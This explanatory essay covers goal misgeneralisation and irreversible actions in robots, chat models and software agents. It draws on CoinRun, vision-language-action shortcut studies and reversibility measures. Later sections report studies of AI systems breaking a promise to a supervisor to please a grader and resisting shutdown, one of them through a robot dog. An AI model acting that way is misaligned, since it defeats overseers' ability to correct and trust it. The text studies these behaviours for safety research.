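# Irreversible actions by robots, chat models and software agents: what one misgeneralised decision can cost

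## The claim that a robot's mistake costs more, and the reply

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system, in a situation unlike its training, remains competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers first demonstrated it in simple video games. Language models now run software and steer machines as well as answer questions. Some researchers argue that a single case of goal misgeneralisation does more harm in a robot than in a chat model, because physical effects happen fast, get little review and can't be undone. Others reply that software already takes actions that nobody can reverse.

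Suppose developers want a model to put things where they belong, but it learns to make rooms look tidy instead. Both goals call for the same moves in the training rooms, so the model scores very well. Later, a patient who keeps a week's pills loose on the nightstand asks for help tidying the bedroom. If the model can only chat, it recommends sweeping everything off the surfaces into a bin bag, and the patient remembers the pills and ignores the advice. If it is a software agent tidying a shared folder, it deletes every file that has no obvious home, including some that have no other copy. If it controls a robot in the bedroom, it drops the pills in the bin. A pharmacy can replace them, but perhaps not before that night's dose.

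### Chat models, software agents and robots

A chat model is a language model whose only output is text that a person reads and may act on. A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code, deleting files or sending messages. A robot is any machine that moves in the world under AI control, including factory arms, humanoids and self-driving cars. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into motor commands.

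These are names for deployments more than for models, and one model can move between them. *Robot-Use Agents* describes how a software update can be enough to let an agent read a robot's sensors and send commands to its motors. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. The same tasks appeared in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Across all six models, the share of episodes with a hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three models with downloadable weights account for the rise (one went from 2% to 80%), while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. So for some models, good behaviour in chat is a poor guide to behaviour in a robot. But these figures measure how often a model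 does something harmful, while the dispute is over how much harm each such action does. A model could easily do worse on one measure and no worse on the other.

### Training objective and learned objective

Developers train a neural network by choosing a training objective, which is a way of scoring behaviour, and running an algorithm that adjusts the network until the score is high. They don't write a goal into the network directly, so the goal the trained network pursues, called its learned objective, may differ from the one they trained it for.

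Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed a demanding version of this idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They use "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training algorithms are optimisers in this sense. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below") and its goal a mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the algorithm found that did well in training. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might go to the doors or to whatever is red.

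This has happened in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from the left of a level past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles with skill, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a normally trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain even that small gap. The trained agent apparently got most of its coins because they happened to lie in its path.

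An agent that falls into the lava while pursuing the right goal has suffered a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues think pursuing a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only has accidents. In CoinRun, they found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal.

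That remedy depends on knowing which situations distinguish the two goals, meaning those where the goals call for different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if these situations are rare in training, training can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the goals, and let ε be how far below the best possible score training is allowed to stop. A system that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most one point in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can settle on that system. If a share β of the situations in use distinguish the goals, and the system loses more than C in each, its average loss in use exceeds βC. With the invented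 figures α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the system loses an average of at most 0.01 points in training but more than 0.45 in use.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary pick the training situations in which the system falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In theory, this keeps the shortfall within ε in any situation the adversary could have picked. In grid-world experiments, it reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The method also assumes that developers have built the training situations that would reveal the error, such as a bedroom with pills on the nightstand, and can score the system's behaviour in them correctly.

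None of this requires the system to be an optimiser in Hubinger's sense. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by behaviour alone. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in the new setting, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The definition leaves open whether the network contains anything like a representation of "tidy". A true optimiser might pursue its wrong goal more consistently in unfamiliar surroundings, because it computes its actions from that goal. This could affect how often the error recurs, but a single error that puts the pills in the bin does the same harm either way.

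### The claim

The case that a robot's mistake costs more runs as follows, with "misgeneralised action" standing for a single action that serves a diverged goal.

1. A diverged goal can pass unnoticed in training and show itself only after deployment.
2. Text leaves a chance to correct the error before it does harm, and physical action does not.
3. Physical action happens too fast for a person to review it.
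4. So each misgeneralised action costs more in a robot than in a chat model.

CoinRun and the proof about rare situations both support the premise about hidden goals, and a more general result underlies them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training that cannot distinguish the intended goal from a seriously different one and has no other way of choosing between equally capable agents. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal under new conditions. The proof establishes that this is possible but gives no probability. The goal may also not stay hidden until deployment, since a good test, such as moving the coin, exposes it earlier.

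The premise about text and physical action has several advocates. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper by Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, argues that text models face a human bottleneck. A text model with a physically harmful goal has to persuade a person to carry it out, and the person may refuse or lose interest, while a robot can act without anyone's agreement. Häon and Stocking set aside ordinary clumsiness. Published success rates for current robot models are around 80 to 90% in controlled benchmarks, and manufacturers will have to fix the remaining failures to sell their robots. Häon and Stocking worry instead about a robot that does very well in evaluation and then causes unexpected harm, which is how a misgeneralised goal would look. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving takes a similar view in *understanding and tracking developments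 in robotics*, which says that today's physical pathways to harm mostly run through humans and that robotics opens new ones.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in a 2026 post that launched the research lab Convergent Robotics, call direct interaction with the environment the most dangerous property of physical AI, because it often makes consequences irreversible. They add that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how quickly anyone can correct a fault. They also support the premise about speed, since part of a robot's AI has to run in a fast loop of sensing and acting. However, their definition of physical AI excludes systems that act through human intermediaries, so the absence of a person between decision and effect, which they contrast with chat models, is partly a result of the definition.

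Academic roboticists have made the same point about physical effects, but they worry about a different cause. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) starts from robots that people trick into unsafe actions, and calls for layers of safeguards that take account of context. Co-author Vijay Kumar says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that online guardrails are not enough for actions with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects".

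An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why irreversibility matters to the argument. An agent in a grid world earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster the more of them are left. The agent learns as it goes, and nobody resets the world. Early on it is so bad at chopping that any improvement earns more reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" look like the same goal. Once it gets good at chopping, it clears the forest. If the trees always regrow at least slowly, the agent goes through a long stretch of almost no reward, learns restraint, and the forest recovers. If the regrowth rate can fall to zero, the trees die out permanently, whatever the agent learns later. The misgeneralised goal is the same in both cases, and the damage depends on whether the environment can recover.

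Still, the conclusion follows only with a further premise, that the effects are of comparable size. A robot that throws away yesterday's newspaper has done something permanent but trivial. Bad medical advice from a chat model can do far more harm if the reader follows it, and whether readers catch such errors in time is an empirical question.

### The reply

The grid world with the trees is also a computer program, which leads to the reply. One can accept that a goal can diverge unnoticed and that robots move quickly, but still object that the contrast between text and physical action leaves out software agents, which have no body and often take actions that can't be undone.

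Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Their draft labels put 333 tools in the lowest class, broadly those that only read. They label 115 of the other 203, or 57%, irreversible. The labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, though 67 of the 73 mismatches were more severe than the draft label and six were milder. The count doesn't measure how often agents use these tools, but it does show that irreversible actions are an ordinary part of what developers offer to agents.

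*Task-State Governance* (2026) lists deleted account archives and completed financial settlements as irreversible, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data already copied. The most useful grading for this dispute, in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), rates drafts and recommendations for a person as fully reversible, and wire transfers and regulatory filings as irreversible. This supports half of the original claim, since text that waits for a reader is rated as safer. But the grading separates advising from acting, which puts a bank transfer in the same category as a robot arm's movement.

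If the reply is right, a robot's mistake may still do more harm than a chat model's, but the wider conclusion that having a body makes the difference is wrong. Its proponents could answer that people built the digital environment, so they can copy it, rehearse an action on the copy, hold the action for approval and restore a backup, whereas a simulation of a kitchen only approximates the kitchen. This is a real advantage for software, provided that someone has set these things up beforehand. Waghmare and Sufi's own classifier makes no backups, so whoever deploys the agent has to arrange them.

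Proponents also concede that a single robot failure is usually local, such as an injury or a crash, whereas one command from a software agent can affect every customer in a database. They are concerned about shared-weight failures, in which every copy of a model makes the same error when it meets the same conditions. But software agents run from shared weights too. Häon and Stocking also concede that, for now, a frontier AI system could more easily get people to do things in the physical world than do them with a robot. Part of the claim is therefore a forecast about robots more capable than today's.

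A person who has to decide on a particular deployment can get some way without settling the general dispute, by working through these questions in order:

1. Has the system learned a wrong goal, or does it aim at the right one and fumble?
2. Can anyone with the means at hand undo the effect?
3. Could a person or an automatic check step in before the effect occurs?
4. What does the record show for robots, for people who act on a chat model's text, and for software agents?
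5. How much harm builds up before a corrected version replaces the faulty one?

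## How to tell a wrong goal from a clumsy failure

A robot that drops the wrong object in a bin may have reached for the right one and missed, or it may have done what it learned to do. A single accident rarely shows which. Researchers can often find out by separating the task from a cue that always accompanied it in training, as they did in CoinRun by moving the coin. A system that lacks the skill will fumble in ways that vary between attempts, while a system with a wrong goal will competently and repeatedly do something else.

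### Separating the task from the cue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) measured this distinction in VLAs. They trained each model on two simulated tabletop tasks, each with its own camera angle. The angle doesn't affect what the robot should do, but it predicted the task perfectly during training. In the test, they swapped the angles, so the robot got the instruction for one task and the view previously paired with the other. They counted how often the robot did the instructed task and how often it went for the other one, judging the latter by whether the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

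| Model | Success, familiar view | Success, swapped view | Wrong task, swapped view | Neither, swapped view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

With the swapped view, π0 and SmolVLA have about equally low success rates. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, went for the wrong bowl almost every time, which looks more like a wrong goal than clumsiness. The much smaller SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl, so its failures look clumsy.

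The "neither" column covers everything the experimenters did not think to count, including the actions of a robot with some third goal unrelated to either task. Such a robot would look clumsy, so the test can detect only wrong goals that somebody has guessed at. The test also needs a fair number of trials. If a robot makes no wrong-task attempts in 40 swapped trials, its true rate of such attempts could still be 7%, because a robot with that rate would make none in 40 trials about one time in twenty.

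The distinction matters for estimating damage because the two kinds of failure add up differently. Suppose a robot fails to grasp one cup in ten for no reason anyone can find. A second try usually works, since the robot fails twice in a row on only one cup in a hundred, and ordinary testing gives a fair estimate of how often it will fail. Another robot does the wrong task whenever the light comes from the left. Trying again doesn't help, and testing won't reveal the problem if the light in the lab comes from the right. This robot also does the wrong task well, gripping the wrong object firmly and dropping it in the bin, and every copy of the model will make the same mistake in the same light.

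Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain what causes some of the scattered failures. Many vision-language-action models use a continuous function to turn a random draw of noise into a movement, so nearby draws give nearby movements. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. If some draws send it left and others send it right, some draws in between must send it into the island. Soh and Lim prove that the probability of such a draw is above zero however much data the model was trained on. Designers can avoid the problem by giving up one of the routes or by having the model make a discrete choice between them first. Whether the robot hits the island depends on the draw, so a robot that has just failed may well succeed next time.

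Clumsy failures can have triggers too. SmolVLA succeeded in 62% of episodes with the familiar view but only 10% with the swapped one. The swapped view led to botched attempts rather than competent attempts at a task nobody requested.

### How a robot comes to ignore its instruction

π0 receives the instruction along with the images, so it may seem odd that training doesn't teach it to use both. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, trace the problem to the data. A demonstration consists of many camera frames, each with its own movement, and a single instruction. The frames usually give the instruction away. If there is a drawer in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

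Their argument takes a few lines. Write *v* for the image, ℓ for the instruction and *a* for the action. The entropy H(x | y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. The lowest training loss a policy can reach is the uncertainty about the demonstrated action given whatever the policy uses. That is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that uses image and instruction, and H(a | v) for one that uses the image alone. The gap between them is the information that action and instruction share once the image is fixed, and one can work it out from either side:

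H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

The last term cannot be negative, so the gap is at most H(ℓ | v). If the scene nearly determines the task, so that H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, then

H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε

In words, the best policy that never reads the instruction loses at most ε compared with the best policy that does.

Suppose a kitchen robot learns two tasks from equal numbers of demonstrations: putting the mug in the dishwasher and putting the milk carton in the bin. The mug demonstrations take place in the morning with the blind up, and the carton demonstrations in the evening with the blind down, except for one demonstration in a hundred. Without the image, there is one bit of uncertainty about which instruction applies. Seeing the blind reduces this to 0.08 bits (−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01), so ε is 0.08. A policy that chooses the task by whether the blind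 is up or down is right in 99% of the demonstrations, but wrong half the time in a household where people ask for either task at any hour. If someone asks the robot to put the mug in the dishwasher in the evening, it may throw out a full carton of milk.

Like the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the bound shows which policies training can settle on, but not which one it will. Xu and colleagues argue that training tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the derivation, and the table above is evidence against any simple version of it, since five models trained on the same two tasks had wrong-task rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Gerigk and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the vision-language model inside the VLA, and that neither that model's size nor its general benchmark scores predict the result.

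If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" follows almost the same path, the instruction alone nearly determines the movement. A policy can then score well while barely using the bowl's position.

### Goal or habit

Doing the wrong task does not by itself show that a system has a wrong goal in a strong sense. A habit ties a cue to a familiar movement, whereas a system with a goal will try other ways to reach an outcome when the usual ones fail. Goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues define by behaviour alone, falls between the two.

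Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA without instructions. It averaged 44.6% on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. They take this as a sign that standard VLAs often ignore language, but on its own the result supports only the weaker claim that these 24 tasks can't reveal whether a model uses language.

Their next experiment used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. The model without instructions scored 86% or more in the three groups where each scene goes with one task. In the fourth group, where one scene serves several tasks, it scored 9.8%, while the normal model, which gets instructions, scored 97.4%. So the normal model did use its instructions where it needed them to fit the training data. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, the model without instructions scored close to zero, even though its training loss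 was fairly near the normal model's (0.13 against 0.08). These experiments establish that the shortcut in the derivation exists in real datasets and that ordinary scoring can miss it, but they don't show a wrong goal, or even a habit, in a model that does get instructions.

Telling a wrong goal from a clumsy failure requires looking at what a normally trained model does when it fails. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) altered scenes and instructions in 381 trials of π0.5, the successor to π0, and labelled each result. In 69% of trials the arm followed a behaviour from its training. Usually it did the task originally paired with the scene (52% of all trials), but sometimes a changed instruction set off a different demonstrated task (15%), and the rest were mixtures. The arm did what the change required, or nearly, in 27% of trials, and only 4% broke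 down into movement with no recognisable purpose. Results were similar for GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, with 73% familiar behaviour and 14% correct or nearly so.

Some of these trials help show whether the arm was acting out of habit. When the experimenters swapped two objects, the arm often went to the place where the requested object used to be. When they left the objects in their usual places and moved the requested one by 10 cm, the arm followed it. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one now in the requested object's old place. In all nine of these trials, the arm tracked the wrong object to its shifted position. A robot replaying a fixed movement would have closed its gripper on empty air, so this is more than rote repetition. It still falls short of a goal in the strong sense, because the arm only adjusted a practised movement and did not find a new way to reach an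 outcome.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the network's internal state that guides the arm's movements during one task with the state from another task. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. Because the replacement also cut the arm off from the live image, this failure is only weak evidence that the state holds a direction to move in rather than a goal.

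Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the robot be capable of the right action, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence on this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. When they moved the requested object, the robot model π0.5 mostly reached for its old location, even though the network's attention from the object's name had shifted to its new position in the image. They then separately cut two routes by which the instruction can affect movement, one through the image and one direct. The intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, compared with none when the image route was cut and 64 when the direct route was cut. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without further training, raised π0.5's success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

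So π0.5 already had part of the ability it needed, but a learned link between words and places overrode it. That fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation reasonably well. The older π0 makes mistakes that look much the same from the outside, but neither cut led its arm to the moved object, so its failure may be closer to a missing ability.

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs. When they kept the scene the same but changed the request, three of the models still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. One of the three, SmolVLA, had made no wrong-task attempts when the cue was a camera angle, so a model can pass the test with one cue and fail it with another.

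### What the remedies reveal

Gerigk and colleagues propose a method called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the visual part of the network is adjusted so that the classifier fails. This makes the visual cue an unstable guide to the task and the instruction a better one. In the camera-angle test, π0's wrong-task rate fell from 99% to 0% and its success rate rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss in familiar scenes. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs; after the third, the robot still did the wrong task about 90% of the time.

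A repeat of the test used a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the correct side. When the cues were swapped, SmolVLA-V1 reached with the wrong arm in all 40 trials, while a version trained with scrubbing placed the cup correctly in all 40. There was only one training run per condition, but the results show that both the problem and the remedy carry over to hardware. In simulation, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed network's image features, so the cue was still present but no longer determined the action.

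More varied demonstrations also help, much as moving a few coins did in CoinRun. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30 trials, and in 35 when each training step also paired demonstrations of the same instruction in different layouts. In simulation, more demonstrations of the original kind did little to close the gap.

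None of this fully solves the problem. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on tasks with moved objects or changed requests. Lian and colleagues' method, designed to make VLAs follow instructions, did better than π0.5 when the request changed but worse when the objects moved, so it partly replaced one shortcut with the other. It averaged 14%, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 27% for the best version of the method proposed in *APT*.

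### A language model that goes by its grader

Some wrong goals are hard to tell apart from the right one. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program that scores answers, gives a language model its reward. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, but the two goals call for the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

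Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed a model's beliefs to test whether it was seeking reward. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the model follows the grader's preferences, the copy trained on the first set should be less honest.

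They tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did after the completion documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader would reward honesty.

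The same trend appeared in neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented EU law, though the rise was small or uncertain on some tests. The balance among the other three changed much less.

This comes closer to a goal than anything in the robot experiments. The documents describe what each party prefers but don't show a model acting on those preferences, so the model had to work out for itself what to do. In some runs it did so explicitly in its written reasoning. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of task they tested. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, and only the second would be hiding a long-term goal.

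The finding also casts doubt on varied demonstrations, the remedy that works for robots. They help because they make the shortcut score badly. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward also scores well in each new situation, so training doesn't correct it.

### Resisting shutdown

A robot that resisted being switched off to protect an aim of its own would be a much stronger case of a wrong goal. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The main objection is that unclear instructions can explain such results.

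Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* makes this objection to an earlier, text-only experiment. In that experiment, a model told to finish a set of maths problems learns partway through that its next step will shut it down, which would leave the problems unfinished. When told in advance that it must allow a shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of runs. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority, and how to proceed, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs where the instructions added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time under the same instructions.

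Clear instructions have not always stopped models from resisting shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They found that the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction all affected resistance, but that some remained. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. He reports that it still resisted in 67% of runs after one clarification and in 2% after the most emphatic one.

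A commenter on the Google DeepMind post gives a better reply. A model may still recognise that staying switched on would help with almost any task, but comply because explicit instructions carry more weight with it. That is possible, but an ordinary push to finish the assigned task explains the results just as well. Putting the model in a robot dog doesn't help decide between these explanations. Palisade Research reports that explicit instructions reduced the resistance there too, though not to zero in simulation.

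Experiments have measured wrong-task behaviour in robots, and under certain conditions some VLAs show it nearly every time. None of these experiments shows a robot pursuing a hidden long-term goal. A robot that has only learned to respond to the wrong cue is easier to deal with than one with such a goal, since it has no reason to work around a person who steps in, and the behaviour should stop once someone finds the cue and removes it. Anyone choosing a robot can ask which cues the supplier has separated from the task, how many trials it ran for each, and how often the robot competently did the wrong thing, because a success rate alone doesn't include this information.

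## How to decide whether an action can be undone

Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what counts as the earlier state, who has to restore it and what has happened in the meantime. If a wrong goal makes a robot put a cup on the wrong shelf, someone can move it back in a few seconds, but a cup that the robot drops and breaks is lost.

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has a precise definition. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action is possible when certain facts hold, and it makes some facts true and others false. They call an action *a* uniformly reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of later actions, π, leads back to the start from every state *s* in S where the action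 is possible:

π(a(s)) = s

Whether an action can be undone may depend on S, the set of starting states considered. If a robot switches off a lamp that was on, switching it on again restores the room. If the robot presses "off" without checking, the lamp ends up off whether or not it was on before, and no fixed sequence of actions can restore both possible starting states. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* that no recovery budget is large enough to solve this problem. Overwriting a file or clearing a table presents the same problem, and reversing either requires a record of what was there before.

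The definition also leaves out the cost of recovery. In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a shopping agent can take an item out of the basket for one unit of cost. Once it has placed the order, restoring the full basket costs 3 units if the shop hasn't shipped the item (cancel, search, add again) and 12 if it has, because a return costs 10. Even 12 is optimistic, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, which leaves the cost with no upper limit.

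They then examined 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. Their method found some way to undo 900 of them, but could guarantee a limit on the cost for only 383. For another 506, the recovery plan works eventually but may take any number of attempts (504 of these come from a single problem). The method proved 158 actions irreversible and left 813 undecided.

The definition also leaves out time and anyone who saw the changed state. A planner's state contains only the facts somebody wrote into the model. If those facts include the messages on a server but not what customers have read, deleting a sent message counts as fully restoring the earlier state.

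### How much an action closes off

A yes-or-no definition gives the same answer for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a graded measure. Let R(x; y) be how easily an agent in state x can reach state y, from 0 (impossible) to 1. Let s be the current state and s′ a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss of access to all possible states:

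d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a vase can be on the left of a table, on the right, or broken. It starts on the left, and a robot can move it or break it in one step. If the robot moves it to the right, all three states can still be reached, so d = 0. If the robot breaks it, two of the three can never be reached again, so d = 2/3. A discount can account for the time it takes to reach a state. If each step multiplies R by 0.9, moving the vase gives d = 0.03, because putting it back takes a step, and breaking it gives d = 0.63.

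With several such vases, each combination of positions is a separate state, and breaking k vases gives d = 1 − 1/3ᵏ without the discount. That is 0.67 for one vase, 0.89 for two and 0.96 for three, so five broken vases score almost the same as a hundred. The measure also gives every state the same weight, though people care about some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, and acknowledge that nobody can compute the exact measure outside very small worlds.

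Relative reachability still improves on the plain definition. In one experiment, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The short route left the box stuck in a corner. On the longer route, the agent could push the box back later, but would then be on the other side of it, so neither route allowed an exact return to the start. A penalty for losing the starting state was therefore equally large for both routes, and the agent took the short one. When the penalty was based on relative reachability, the agent took the longer one.

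The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In another experiment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent whose penalty compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. In a third experiment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

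People sometimes want an action that can't be undone, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A measure of reversibility therefore can't replace a judgement about harm.

### Five classes of action

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with the means available. Some irreversible actions still allow compensation, such as a refund or repair, which makes up for the effect without restoring that state. Waghmare and Sufi use "irreversible" more narrowly, for actions that allow neither restoration nor compensation. They sort the tools in their registry into five classes and suggest a rule for each.

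| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for an agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
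| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

R4 thus holds 21.5% of the 536 tools.

An action belongs to class R1 only if the earlier state can be restored exactly. This requires that someone recorded that state in full, that the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed log may meet only the first of these conditions.

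These conditions are hard to apply from a description of a tool. Only about half of Sufi's ratings matched the registry, and the disagreement was greatest over restorable actions (R1). Sufi agreed with only one of 31 R1 labels and rated the other 30 as more severe, but agreed with 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could undo it. Most of the ratings began as AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches, so they don't establish which label is right, but they suggest that "restorable" is the label to check first.

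Researchers also disagree about which actions can be compensated for. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar four-class scheme and count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to an outsider in R4 because the reader can't unlearn it. The content of the message matters more than the tool that sends it, since a correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked diagnosis.

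### When restoring the past destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo methods on files and databases. In one test, an agent edits a file, a second writer edits another paragraph, and someone then tries to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. A method that compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, this method left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

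The database test had the same problem, but it was harder to notice. An agent created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state but destroyed the row. An automatic check that compared the two states would have reported success. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved its own. Undoing the latest change then removed the colleague's entry from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

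Whether a command can be undone can also depend on the machine it runs on. When the testers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Rooms also change, so a robot that restores a dining room to match a photograph taken this morning will clear away the dinner someone has laid since then.

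### Do guarantees become estimates in the physical world?

People who think a robot's mistakes are more serious point to software's backups and sandboxes (isolated copies for rehearsing an action). They can argue more generally that precautions which provide guarantees in software provide only estimates in the physical world. A room or a body can't be restored from a backup, a dry run of a robot's action is only as accurate as the simulation, and the robot's log contains what its sensors detected, which may not be what happened.

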